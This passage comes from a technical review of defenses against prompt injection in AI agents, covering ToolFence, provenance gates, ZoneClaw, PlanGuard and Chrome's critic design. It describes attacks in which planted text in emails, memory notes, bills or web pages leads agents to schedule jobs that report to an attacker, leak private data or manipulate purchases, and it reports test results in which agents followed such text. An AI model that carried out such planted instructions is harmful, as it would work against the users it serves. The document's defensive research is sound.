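Boundary adaptation had its largest effect on MCPTox. With the authority check alone, the agent refused 99.3% of cases. Adding boundary adaptation cut refusals to 1.6% without increasing successful attacks.

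The study also gives reason to doubt that PACE-P reduces task completion only slightly. On its 60 AgentDyn cases, completion fell from 66.7% to 33.3%, although the same model lost only three points on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark percentages correspond to a net loss of 16 completed tasks across 560 cases, which is smaller than the net loss of 20 in the 60 cases alone. The undefended runs were separate, so the figures needn't match exactly, but a gap this large needs an explanation. Each combination also had only one run.

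### A small test with adaptive attacks

Li and colleagues also tested attacks that changed in response to the defense. They used 30 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals from AgentDojo, ten each from Slack, travel and workspace. A second copy of the Qwen model rewrote the planted text after seeing the results of earlier versions, including which of PACE's tests had rejected them. It had up to 50 attempts at each pair.

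Attacks succeeded against an undefended agent on 21 of the 30 pairs, nine of them only after rewriting. None succeeded against PACE-P, but with so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends up to 11.4%. The agent tried to do what the attacker wanted 157 times, across 14 of the pairs, and PACE-P blocked every attempt. These blocked attempts are better evidence than the zero alone because they show that PACE-P stopped attacks that had already influenced the model.

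But the adaptive test included only goals that clearly fell outside the user's authority. Li and colleagues had checked all 629 AgentDojo combinations and found that the permission test alone would reject the attacker's call in 375 of them. The 30 pairs came from these 375. PACE's other tests may catch some of the remaining 254, but the adaptive test included none of them. Those cases are harder for an authority check because the attacker wants something similar to what the user requested. They are especially common in banking, where the permission test rejected only 60 of 144 attacks. The adaptive test left out banking.

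Li and colleagues say they did not test stronger attacking models or attacks on untracked changes to data. PACE can lose track of a value when a model rewords or translates it, and it can't detect effects that a tool's specification omits. The paper doesn't report how much time PACE adds.

### ToolFence and values from a named source

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) addresses the case that PACT's default rule handles badly. A user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill. The agent has to take the recipient from that bill but must not accept a different one from another message.

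Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a language model converts the user's request into permissions. It receives only the request and trusted tool specifications. Each permission names a tool, the stage of the task at which the agent may use it and usually a maximum number of uses. It also binds each argument in one of three ways:

- The value must match one in the user's request or a trusted record.
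- The value must come from a particular field in the output of a particular tool.
- The agent may choose the value, because it has no bearing on security.

The second kind of binding allows the payment to the recipient named in the bill. Ordinary software checks each call against these permissions and deducts a use when the payment goes through, so the agent can't repeat it.

If the task turns out to require a step that the initial permissions omit, ToolFence uses a separate model to decide whether the user's request justifies a new permission. When reviewing a reusable permission, this model receives information about which tool the agent would call and where each argument would come from, but not the argument values. ToolFence is therefore partly probabilistic, and a wrong decision by the reviewing model can widen what the agent may do.

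ToolFence's tests give stronger support for checking arguments than PACT's did. Li, Cao and Xiao sorted AgentDojo's 629 cases and found that 524 attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. Another 85 use only tools the task needs but change an argument, such as the recipient. The other 20 fit neither group. A list of permitted tools can't stop the 85, nearly half of which are in banking. On another benchmark, ASB, removing the argument bindings raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0% with Llama 3.3 70B and barely changed task completion. Removing the option to add permissions left attacks rare but reduced task completion under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, lower than with no defense.

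On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero, while task completion fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. CaMeL also stopped every attack but completed only 43.1% of the tasks. On 200 AgentDojo cases, ToolFence took an average of 10.3 seconds per case, compared with 6.3 for an undefended agent and 81.7 for CaMeL.

ToolFence was much less effective on AgentLAB, which spreads an attack over several records that the agent reads during a long task. With Qwen3-max, 29.4% of attacks still succeeded, down from 76.3% without a defense, and 38.3% succeeded with Llama 3.3 70B. Li, Cao and Xiao explain that these attacks can make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the task, so the reviewing model may grant a permission that is too broad. The attacks were fixed in advance and tuned to a different model, so an attacker who adapted to ToolFence might do better.

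## Tracking origin through memory, scheduled jobs and other agents

PACT, PACE and ToolFence follow data through a single task. An assistant that runs continuously can read an email today, save a note about it and act on the note weeks later, when the email is no longer in its context. In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) specify a provenance gate for this kind of agent in detail and prove a theorem about it, but they haven't measured how well it works.

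Maloyan and Namiot's main example is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. It reads messages from several channels, keeps a long-term memory, writes its own skills, schedules jobs and runs commands, all under its owner's identity. They use the term "sleeper channel" for an injection that the agent stores in its memory, a skill or a scheduled job, and that takes effect later through another part of the system without further action by the attacker.

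### An email that becomes a scheduled job

Suppose a stranger emails the agent a tip about a daily health check, with a web address. The agent's memory software saves a note that summarizes the email and includes the address. Days later, the owner tells the agent to "set up that daily health-check we got the email about". The agent finds the note and creates a scheduled job that reports to the stranger's address.

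OpenClaw lets only the owner create scheduled jobs, but that rule doesn't help here because the owner did ask for this job. This is a delayed form of Hardy's confused deputy problem, since the job runs later with the owner's authority but uses an address supplied by a stranger. The owner can see which tool the agent is calling but not that the address came from the email. The version of OpenClaw that Maloyan and Namiot examined, from April 2026, could also ask the owner to approve shell commands. That check was based on the command itself rather than the source of its contents, and it didn't cover scheduled jobs.

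### How the record of sources grows

The gate attaches a source tag to everything the agent takes in. The tag records the channel, the principal (the person or account that sent it) and the device. The owner decides which pairs of principal and device to trust. Trusting a whole channel, such as email, would be too broad because strangers can use it.

For each item b, the software keeps the tags it arrived with, τ(b), and the accumulated tags of everything that contributed to it, Π(b). When the agent makes a new item from items b₁ to bₙ, the new item inherits all their tags:

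Π(f(b₁, …, bₙ)) = ⋃ᵢ (τ(bᵢ) ∪ Π(bᵢ))

The note about the health check therefore carries the stranger's tag, and so does anything the agent later writes from it. FIDES's labels spread similarly, but here the record must also persist in storage between sessions.

A simpler record of origin would fail when an agent restates a web page in its own words, because the result looks like the agent's own harmless memory. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this laundering and argues that a memory's authority should depend on its recorded origin, which rewriting can't change. Maloyan and Namiot apply the same idea to tool calls. The text of a call has no source tag because the model wrote it, but the call inherits the tags of everything in the model's context, so it keeps the stranger's tag even if the model rephrases the stranger's note.

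The software keeps a list of everything that has entered the context since the session began, including earlier turns, tool results, skills and retrieved notes. If it summarizes old material to save space, the summary keeps the tags of what it replaced. The gate counts everything on this list, plus the text and arguments of the call, as a cause of the next action. If the software can't list all the causes, it blocks the action.

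### The allow rule and one-time approval

The gate uses a closed list of consequential actions, C. An action belongs on the list if its effect reaches outside the agent's process, lasts beyond the session or changes something another principal will later read. The list includes sending messages, changing scheduled jobs, writing files outside a scratch area, installing or running skills, and most shell commands. It also includes reading the owner's contacts, which the gate limits to ten reads in 24 hours by default. The gate blocks any unlisted action that would change something.

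Let T be the set of trusted tags and Π_α the combined tags of all the causes of action α. The rule is:

Allow(α) ⇔ kind(α) ∈ C ∧ wf(α) ∧ (Π_α ⊆ T ∨ attest(α))

The condition wf(α) means the list of causes is complete and each cause has a known source. In addition, either all the sources must be trusted or the owner must approve the action, attest(α). In the health-check example, Π_α includes the stranger's tag, so the gate blocks the job unless the owner approves it.

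The gate ties each approval to one exact action through a digest, a short code computed from the action's details:

δ(α) = H(kind, causes, arguments, target, owner's device)

If the address in the job changes, the digest changes and the approval no longer matches. An approval also has an expiry time and a random number that works only once, so the agent can't repeat an approved action. The approval reaches the gate through a separate, hardware-protected channel that the model can't write to. The gate will ignore an attacker's planted claim that the owner has already agreed.

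The digest covers the action in its final form, after the software has filled in defaults and standardized the arguments. Until version 2026.4.2, OpenClaw's approvals left out some settings that the software later applied, so an attacker could influence how an approved command ran, according to *GHSA-98ch-45wp-ch47* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws.

Such precise approvals may be awkward to use. The digest includes the list of causes, so an approval would apparently stop matching if the agent read another message before making the call. An approval works only once, but it can authorize creating a job that runs every day. Maloyan and Namiot propose showing the owner the full details of the action on a separate device, but they accept that people will sometimes misread the details when they are long.

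### Warning the model or enforcing the rule outside it

Maloyan and Namiot compare three levels of protection. At D0, there is no gate, and the software carries out every action the model proposes. At D1, the software tracks sources and shows them to the model, which is supposed to refuse actions that depend on untrusted ones. D2 keeps the same records but leaves the decision to the allow rule, which ordinary software enforces. (A further level, D3, adds a signed list of permitted actions for each skill and builds on the Agents Rule of Two, a limit on which powers an agent may combine.)

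OpenClaw already had a form of D1 that put markers around outside text and added a security warning. Maloyan and Namiot gave an unnamed frontier reasoning model this warning, the note containing the attacker's address, and the owner's request. In 19 of 20 trials, the model produced a valid call that would have created the job with the attacker's address. In the other, it returned an empty result. A two-stage version of the test led to the attacker's outcome in 7 of 10 trials.

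The warning wasn't enough in these trials, and we can't tell whether it helped at all because Maloyan and Namiot report no comparison without it. The example is also unusually hard for a model to refuse. The owner had specifically asked for the health check in the email, so using the address from the email looks like following instructions, and a better-trained model might still do it. Only the owner knows whether that sender should be trusted with the reports, which is a good reason to ask them.

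### What the theorem assumes

The theorem states that every action D2 lets through either has only trusted sources or has a fresh approval from the owner for exactly that action. It rests on seven assumptions:

1. Every read and write of tracked data passes through one of ten checkpoints.
2. The software sets source tags from the sender's verified identity, and the model can't edit them.
3. The software can list everything that influenced an action, or else it blocks the action.
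4. Approvals arrive only through the separate channel.
5. The software itself verifies who signed each approval.
6. A permanent record of used approvals prevents reuse, even if two calls arrive at once.
7. Different actions have different digests, for all practical purposes.

If these conditions hold, the result follows almost directly from the allow rule, so the difficulty is in meeting them. The first is probably the hardest. If a skill can act without passing a checkpoint, the gate can't stop it, so Maloyan and Namiot consider a sandbox around the agent mandatory. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an allowed action is harmless, because text that a trusted colleague pastes in from outside counts as trusted, as it does under GitHub's labels.

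The paper's published code implements the decision rule and passes 42 tests. Of these, 23 check the rule, and 13 check that the parts of OpenClaw's code that the design relies on exist where expected. Three replay the health-check attack in a simulated system, where D0 and D1 let it through and D2 blocks it. The last three test a version with checkpoints around the scheduling path, using stand-ins for two OpenClaw functions. That version blocks the attack and allows a job that comes only from the owner.

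It has five of the ten checkpoints, which cover incoming messages, writing to memory, reading from memory, constructing tool calls and changing scheduled jobs. The missing five cover creating skills, loading them, running shell commands, writing files and sending data out. The theorem requires all ten, so it doesn't yet apply to any working system.

Nobody has measured the attack success rate or the task completion rate with the gate in place. Maloyan and Namiot published a plan for a follow-up study with at least 200 runs for each combination of scenario and protection level. It would include attackers who adapt to the defense and 50 harmless tasks to measure lost usefulness. The journal version of their paper still describes this evaluation as future work, and no follow-up had appeared by early December 2026.

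### When everything in context counts as a cause

The harmless tasks may be the harder test for D2, because it has the same over-tainting problem as FIDES but no variables to hide untrusted results in. Once the agent has read one message from a stranger, every later consequential action in that session needs approval. Starting a new session helps only until the agent retrieves a note with an untrusted source. The owner could reduce approval requests by trusting more senders, but text from those senders could then influence actions without approval.

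*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a less strict gate, which counts a source as relevant only if its text or file path reappears in the tool call. The gate still blocked at least one step in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Zhang and colleagues attribute five of the eight blocked steps to legitimate reuse of content, two to mistaken matches on file names and one to correct application of the configured rule. They counted blocked steps rather than failed tasks, so it is unclear how much work a user would have lost.

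AGATE's narrower tracking also weakens security. In one test, a request to delete mail got through after the gate had blocked an earlier attempt. AGATE ties each approval to the exact arguments, as in D2, but by default an approval lasts 30 minutes and can be used three times. Zhang and colleagues also connected AGATE to OpenClaw, but the setup they measured there could only record problems, not block them.

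### Provenance in OpenClaw's memory

OpenClaw has since built provenance into its own memory. According to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, it marks each entry as coming from the owner, the agent, an untrusted source or the system, and stores the mark where the model can't change it by writing text. A background process merges useful notes into the long-term memory that OpenClaw loads at the start of a session. The process removes untrusted notes before a model sees the candidate notes. Under OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* (2026), accepted in August, ordinary code labels each merged entry with the sources of all the entries that went into it.

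This tracking covers much less than D2's. After the agent reads a web page, its messages count as untrusted only until the user's next message. This should reduce over-blocking, but it leaves influence from earlier turns untracked. The tracking also works only for tools that declare that their results come from the network. According to OpenClaw's *Provenance*, the rules don't prevent a tool with file access from writing to memory directly, and they don't make the agent immune to poisoning.

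More importantly, OpenClaw's gate controls what enters long-term memory, not what the agent does. In the health-check example, it would keep the note out of long-term memory, but the agent could still search for the note because the owner had asked about the email. The model would then receive the note with a warning around it, which is D1 again. OpenClaw also turns requests such as "remind me Friday" into scheduled jobs, and its memory documentation describes no provenance check on creating them. Hermes Agent, a similar assistant from Nous Research, prevents scheduled runs from creating more scheduled jobs, but the stated reason is to avoid runaway loops.

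In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of separating trusted from untrusted memory in an agent like OpenClaw. In a preliminary test, they planted a harmless writing convention in the agent's memory, and the agent followed it in 14 of 30 tasks. Their design therefore lets the agent remember outside claims without acting on them. One process reads outside content and stores claims in an untrusted zone, but it can't act on the outside world. The processes that plan and act can't read that zone. A gatekeeper moves a claim into trusted memory only if the user's policy or existing trusted memory supports it. The gatekeeper is a language model, so the defense is probabilistic.

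In the main tests, the agent read the attacker's text in one session and did an ordinary task for the user in the next. In one scenario, the attacker tried to make the agent send hidden copies of the user's email to another address. Across four scenarios and four models, attacks succeeded in 372 of 480 trials without a defense and in 6 of 480 with ZoneClaw. With ZoneClaw, the agent completed the user's task in 458 of the 480 trials. In a separate test, the gatekeeper accepted all three harmless facts in each of 30 trials, so ZoneClaw did not stop the attacks by keeping the agent from learning anything.

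Ma, Lin and colleagues also ran 30 trials with attacks designed around ZoneClaw. None succeeded, but every trial used the same email scenario and model. The results are encouraging for cases where a planted claim fills in a detail the user left out. The health-check example is harder because the owner points the agent to the attacker's email.

### When agents pass work to each other

A message's origin can also be lost when one agent passes it to another. GitLab's security advisories include an OpenClaw flaw in which messages between sessions had no provenance record, so the receiving agent could mistake them for the user's instructions.

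*Can CaMeLs Talk?* demonstrates the problem using three agents, each running CaMeL with minimal policies. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to send the data elsewhere. The instruction changed the program that the notification agent wrote, but not the coordinating agent's or the database agent's. CaMeL's guarantee depends on a genuine request, and the notification agent's request came from another agent and evidently carried text from the database.

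Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested defenses for a larger group, in which a coordinator directed five specialist agents as they analyzed financial documents. They defined 14 types of attack, wrote 50 injected texts for each, and ran each type on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. For each type, they reported the highest success rate among the three models, counting an attack as successful if it made an agent act outside its permitted role. The agents' basic instructions already included an order to reject unauthorized requests.

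Paul and Nandy then added four controls:

- **Signed messages.** Each message between agents carries a cryptographic signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it. Agents set aside unsigned messages.
- **Sanitization.** Software checks the format and length of everything entering or leaving an agent, and a trained classifier looks for instructions.
- **Restricted tools.** Each agent can use only the tools its role requires.
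- **Anomaly detection.** A monitoring agent looks for unusual patterns in the messages.

The table gives the attack success rate by attack route. "Coordination" covers attacks that disrupt how the coordinator assigns and combines work. The last column is the average over the 14 attack types.

| Controls | User input | Tool results | Agent messages | Coordination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
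| Basic instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Sanitization | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Restricted tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four controls together reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. But their category results, weighted the same way as for the 31.2% figure, give about 3.2%. Some of the rates also don't match the number of trials. For instance, a 4.6% success rate on tool results would mean 9.2 successful attacks out of 200. The figures are better treated as approximate.

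Sanitization helped most on its own, mainly because it was the only control that did much against injections in tool results, the most successful attack route. It relies partly on a classifier, which wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. Signing messages sharply reduced attacks between agents but had no effect on attacks through user input or tool results. Restricting tools made the smallest difference overall, since an agent can still misuse the tools it is allowed to use. Paul and Nandy tested each control alone and all four together, but no other combinations, so it isn't clear whether all four are necessary.

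It is hard to explain why signing reduced attacks between agents by 91% in Paul and Nandy's tests. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but an agent that has already followed a planted instruction can still sign its output. The provenance record could show that the output depends on an untrusted document, but Paul and Nandy describe no rule for rejecting a signed message for that reason. Without such a rule, signing should stop forged messages but not misleading ones from genuine agents. The reduction may therefore depend on details of the test system.

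The tests also used a fixed set of injected texts. Paul and Nandy had refined them to get past the agents' basic instructions, not the four added controls, and they expect attackers who adapt to do better. They estimate that the controls add 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second workflow, but didn't report how many legitimate tasks the agents still completed.

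## A critic that does not see the web page: Chrome and PlanGuard

Provenance gates need a record of where each piece of data came from. Google's Chrome browser and PlanGuard, a research system, rely mainly on a second model instead. This model acts as a critic, comparing each action the planner proposes with what the user asked for. Neither design shows the critic web pages or tool results, so planted text can't reach it directly. Google credits the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL as partial inspiration, but in both systems the planner still reads untrusted data and chooses its steps as it goes. (Other critics, such as DeReAct's, look for ordinary mistakes rather than attacks.)

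### A T-shirt order in Chrome

Chrome's agent, auto browse, runs on Google's Gemini models. Google released it as a preview to paying subscribers in January 2026. By October it had reached subscribers in India on desktop and Android, according to *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* (Kanchwala, 2026).

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described the security design a few weeks before the release, using a T-shirt purchase as an example. When the user asks for a T-shirt, the planner reads the shop's page, which may include reviews and advertisements written by strangers, and proposes an action, such as adding a particular shirt to the cart. Google trains the planner on known attacks and uses Spotlighting to steer it toward the user's instructions, but Parker still considers any model that reads web pages inherently vulnerable.

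Before the browser carries out the action, the User Alignment Critic decides whether it serves the user's stated goal. The critic is a separate model, also built with Gemini, and receives only metadata about the action. Parker doesn't list the metadata's contents, so it is unclear whether they would identify the shirt the planner chose or only a button press on the shop's site.

If the critic approves, the browser adds the shirt to the cart. If the critic vetoes the action, it sends feedback to the planner, which works out a new plan. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user, though Parker doesn't say how many failures that takes. Some limit seems necessary, because a veto presumably leaves the planted text in the planner's context, so the next proposal may be no better.

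A critic that read the same review as the planner might follow the same planted instruction. Keeping the page away from the critic removes that risk, but it also gives the critic less information about what the planner is doing. Parker accepts this limitation because the critic has a simpler job, which is only to approve or reject.

Parker says that the web can't poison the critic "directly", but it might still do so indirectly. The planner has read the page, and the critic judges the planner's proposal. If the metadata included words the planner had written, planted text could influence the critic through them. Parker's statement that the critic sees no "unfiltered" web content suggests that Chrome filters what it passes on, but Parker gives no details. The critic is also a language model, so it remains a probabilistic defense.

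### Limits on which sites the agent can use

The critic judges one action at a time. Chrome also uses a feature called Agent Origin Sets to limit which websites the agent can use during a task.

Browsers have long kept websites apart with the same-origin policy, which prevents a script on one site from reading data on another. An origin is roughly a site, defined by the scheme (such as https), host name and port number in its web address. An agent can undo this separation by reading a page on one site and typing what it read into another while the user is logged in to both. In January 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits recommended extending the same-origin policy to agents in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. Agent Origin Sets are Google's attempt at this.

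For each task, a gating function decides which of the sites proposed by the planner are relevant, and sorts them into two sets:

- **Read-only origins** are sites whose content the agent may read.
- **Read-writable origins** are sites where it may also click and type.

Suppose the user asks the agent to collect the ingredients for a recipe and put them in a cart at an online grocer. The recipe site could be read-only and the grocer read-writable. The user's webmail would be in neither set, so an instruction planted in the recipe couldn't make the agent open the webmail. Chrome would also hide from the agent any advertisement on the recipe page that came from an unrelated origin, usually in an iframe (a page embedded in another page).

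The gating function receives no web content either. When the planner tries to open a new site, or a page sends the browser to one, a variant of the User Alignment Critic judges whether the site is relevant to the task. The browser can strictly enforce the resulting limits, but they depend on a model's judgment. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) notes that Google hasn't made clear how it determines relevance or how well that decision withstands malicious input.

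Web addresses need a separate check because an address can carry private data to whoever runs the site, as in the image-link trick that Microsoft blocks. Chrome therefore applies a fixed rule to any address the model writes and allows only known, public ones.

The first release tracked only the read-writable set because, Parker said, it was hard to find the right balance before seeing how people used the agent. In the recipe example, this release would have limited where the agent could click and type, but presumably not which embedded content it could read.

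Even with both sets in place, the agent can carry data from any site it may read to any site where it may type. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in other browsers. In the main test, an agent first handled private information for the user on one page, such as a bank's. It then did a harmless task, such as posting a comment, on a second page where an attacker had planted text. A run counted as a violation only if the agent wrote on the second page exactly the private data the attacker wanted. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, did so in 99 of 150 runs.

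Wang and colleagues didn't test Chrome. If both sites belonged to the same task in Chrome, the origin sets would allow the transfer, and the critic, the injection classifier or the user would have to stop it. Their own defense, SOPGuard, tracks data more closely. It labels data with the site it came from, much as FIDES does, and asks the user before the agent writes it on any other site. In the open-source browser BrowserOS, SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero and added 2% to 6% to the running time.

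### When the user has to step in

Chrome adds three kinds of confirmation to these checks. The agent must ask the user before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information, which Chrome identifies from a fixed list. It must also ask before signing in with a saved password, which the model never receives. Finally, the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, payment, message or other consequential action, and either ask for permission or have the user complete the step. In the T-shirt example, it stops at the payment page and asks the user to take over.

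The table lists these checks. It includes a review of the plan before the task starts, which Google describes in its help page for the feature, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

| Point in the task | What Chrome checks | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Whether the plan fits the request | The user |
| Opening a new site | Whether the site is relevant | A model that receives no web content |
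| Opening an address the model wrote | Whether the address is known and public | A fixed rule |
| Reading a page | Whether it contains planted instructions | A classifier that reads the page |
| Each proposed action | Whether it serves the user's goal | The User Alignment Critic |
| Opening a banking or medical site | Whether the site is on the sensitive list | A fixed rule, then the user |
| Signing in with a saved password | Whether the user permits it | The user |
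| Buying, paying or sending a message | Whether the action needs confirmation | Fixed rules and models, then the user |

The last row is less certain than the two above it. A list can identify a bank's website, but on an unfamiliar shop's site, the system has to recognize which button completes a purchase. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), an August article for Google's business customers, says that Chrome requires human approval before any high-stakes action. But the help page says only that the agent "aims to ask", and adds that the safeguards don't guarantee protection and that the agent might complete a purchase without permission.

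The help page also calls user monitoring the most important protection. That advice is hard to reconcile with why people want such an agent. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that at the launch, Chrome's vice president Parisa Tabriz had auto browse reorder a jacket. She gave it permission to sign in, then switched to another tab and continued her presentation while it worked.

### What outsiders have tested

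Google's automated systems generate malicious websites to try to derail the agent, and its engineers use the attack success rates to judge design changes. Neither Parker's announcement nor Berschadski's article eight months later included those rates. Berschadski also doesn't say whether Chrome now tracks the read-only set. Google offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the agent's security boundaries.

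Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested Chrome and six other browsers with AI agents in January and February 2026. Chrome's agent read the contents of iframes from other origins. It also read what the user had typed into ordinary text boxes, but not password fields. It asked for permission before using other open tabs.

The iframe result is consistent with a release that didn't yet track the read-only set, but the tests couldn't establish the cause. Roesner and Kohlbrenner concluded that auto browse met the conditions for stealing data across sites, provided an attacker could find a working prompt injection. They didn't find one for Chrome. In their only such test, they asked the agent to do whatever the page instructed, and it refused. They attribute the refusal to the model's own guardrails, so it is weak evidence about the User Alignment Critic. They didn't try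 to develop sophisticated injections and warn that a better one might succeed. On their project page, they advise caution with all such browsers and place Chrome among the riskier ones because its agent can do more.

Later reports suggest that attacks on Chrome's agent are possible. According to Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, the security firm Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack in August 2026 that compromised five browser agents, including Gemini. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) describes a different attack, in which a malicious browser extension manipulates the agent. These demonstrations don't measure how often Chrome's defenses fail, or how many attacks the critic stops that the planner would otherwise have carried out.

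### PlanGuard's list of permitted actions

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, April 2026) reports measurements for a related design. Chrome's critic judges each action when the planner proposes it, whereas PlanGuard first lists the actions that the user's request calls for.

A separate model, called the isolated planner, writes this list. Despite its name, it doesn't choose what the agent does next. The agent has its own planner, which reads tool results as usual. The isolated planner receives only the user's instruction, I, and the definitions of the available tools, 𝒯. It produces a reference set of actions:

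S_ref = P(I, 𝒯) = {a₁, …, aₖ}

Each action consists of a tool and the values to pass to it. Planted text can't alter the list of actions because the isolated planner never receives outside content.

PlanGuard then compares every tool call the agent proposes with the list:

1. If the tool and its values exactly match an action on the list, the call goes ahead.
2. If the tool isn't on the list at all, PlanGuard blocks the call.
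3. If the tool is on the list but the values differ, a language model called the intent verifier decides.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of an email, and planted text in the email tells the agent to send a message. The list contains no tool for sending email, so the second rule blocks the call. In another of Gong and Deng's examples, the user asks the agent to delete a temporary folder, and planted text tells the agent to delete a system folder instead. The agent is using the right tool, so this call goes to the verifier.

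The third rule is necessary because two models rarely write everything the same way. The isolated planner might write a date as "last_week" and the agent's planner might write "lastweek". An exact comparison would reject the call, although both mean the same thing.

The verifier receives the user's instruction, the list, the proposed action and the reasoning that the agent's planner wrote before proposing it. The planner may already have read the planted text when it wrote that reasoning, so the verifier is less isolated than the model that wrote the list. Gong and Deng criticize other defenses for trusting a model's account of its own intentions after untrusted text has entered its context. Their verifier is exposed to the same problem, although it treats the planner's account as only one piece of evidence.

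### PlanGuard on InjecAgent

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks on tool-using agents. Some attacks are meant to cause direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a door, and others are meant to steal data. They used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, for the agent and both parts of PlanGuard.

They also told the agent to carry out any command it found in a tool's output. This makes the figures for the undefended agent much less realistic, but it is a sensible way to test a control outside the planner. Otherwise, the model's own resistance to injection could stop some of the attacks, making the control's effect harder to measure.

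| Measure | No defense | Fixed rules only | Rules and verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, direct harm | 56.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, data theft | 88.7% | 0% | 0% |
| False alarms, direct-harm set | (not reported) | 27.0% | 0.97% |
| False alarms, data-theft set | (not reported) | 38.0% | 3.28% |

Overall, Gong and Deng report that the attack success rate fell from 72.8% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 1.49%. The 72.8% is the simple average of the rates for the two attack categories. The same calculation for false alarms gives 2.1%, and Gong and Deng don't explain the difference.

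The rules stopped every attack on their own. The verifier made PlanGuard usable by clearing roughly 26% of the harmless cases in one set and 35% in the other that the rules alone would have blocked.

The verifier's ability to recognize an attack is much less certain. InjecAgent has 17 tools for the users' tasks and 62 for the attackers' goals, so most attacks probably called a tool that wasn't on the list and never reached the verifier. The paper doesn't report how many reached it. Attacks that use a listed tool with the wrong values are harder to catch. AgentDojo has many of these, especially in banking, but Gong and Deng didn't test PlanGuard on it.

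Only part of PlanGuard fits its description as a deterministic firewall. The rule that blocks unlisted tools is deterministic, but a model writes the list. If a call uses a listed tool with values that differ from the plan, a model decides whether to allow it. A perfect score on InjecAgent doesn't guarantee that the model will decide correctly.

Gong and Deng argue that even an attacker who knew the design would struggle to mislead the verifier, partly because tools accept only values in a set format. They didn't test this with adaptive attacks. The argument is fairly strong for a date or an account number, but weaker for a message body, which can contain almost any text.

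Gong and Deng didn't measure PlanGuard's overhead either. It needs a call to the isolated planner for the user's request and a call to the verifier when the values differ. They hope smaller, specialized models could eventually do both jobs. They also didn't report a task completion rate. A low false alarm rate suggests that PlanGuard seldom interferes with harmless work on InjecAgent, but we can't infer from it how PlanGuard would affect longer tasks, where the isolated planner would have to predict more steps.

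### What an isolated critic can miss

An isolated critic is best at catching actions that are clearly unrelated to the task. If the user asked for a T-shirt and the planner tries to open the user's webmail, the critic can detect the mismatch without reading the shop's page.

An attack is much harder to catch when it produces an action the user might have wanted. Suppose a planted review causes the planner to choose one seller's overpriced shirt. The user asked for a shirt to be added to the cart, and the critic can't tell from metadata whether the planner chose this one for its price or because of the review. The site limits don't help because everything happens on the shop's own site. Piet and colleagues' compiled programs are also vulnerable to this kind of outcome manipulation. Chrome's remaining protections are the injection classifier, which may miss the review, and the user, who may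 notice the price on the payment page.

Isolation also causes trouble when the agent has to read something to find out what to do. Gong and Deng give the example "Pay the bill in the email". PlanGuard's isolated planner can work out that the agent should make a payment, but not to whom or how much, because those details are in the email. When the agent proposes a payment, the verifier has no trusted account number to check it against, so it must either risk approving a payment to an attacker or leave the user's bill unpaid. Gong and Deng acknowledge this limitation and plan to extract such details with fixed rules.

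A to-do list in an email would be harder still, as it is for CaMeL, and PlanGuard would block most of the tasks on it. Chrome's critic has no preset list and judges each step as it comes up, so it can approve a step that nobody predicted, such as choosing a delivery time, if the step seems to serve the user's goal. But a vague goal gives it little to judge against. Google's launch post for auto browse, *The new era of browsing*, describes a user who gives the agent a photo as inspiration for a theme party. The agent finds similar items, stays within a budget and applies discount codes. A critic would need to know a lot about the products to judge whether each one belonged in the cart.

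Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead lets the critic in its browser agent see the latest screenshot. The critic can then compare a proposed click with what is on the screen, but text in the screenshot might mislead it. Anthropic reports an attack success rate below 0.08% with Claude Opus 4.8, in internal tests that combine attack techniques known to work. That figure covers all of the agent's defenses together, and without a comparable figure from Google, we can't tell which approach works better.

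A check can use some of the missing context without access to the page. ToolFence, for example, checks a payment's recipient against the bill that the user named. If the bill is fraudulent, though, the payment still goes through.

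## A critic that checks for mistakes: DeReAct

Even without an attacker, an agent may run a malformed command, overlook a requirement or declare a job done when it isn't. In a ReAct loop, only the planner can catch these mistakes, because it approves its own actions and decides when to stop. DeReAct, a design that researchers at Amazon and Apple published in October 2026, gives both decisions to other models. Its critic looks mainly for errors, whereas Chrome's critic and PlanGuard look for actions the user didn't ask for.

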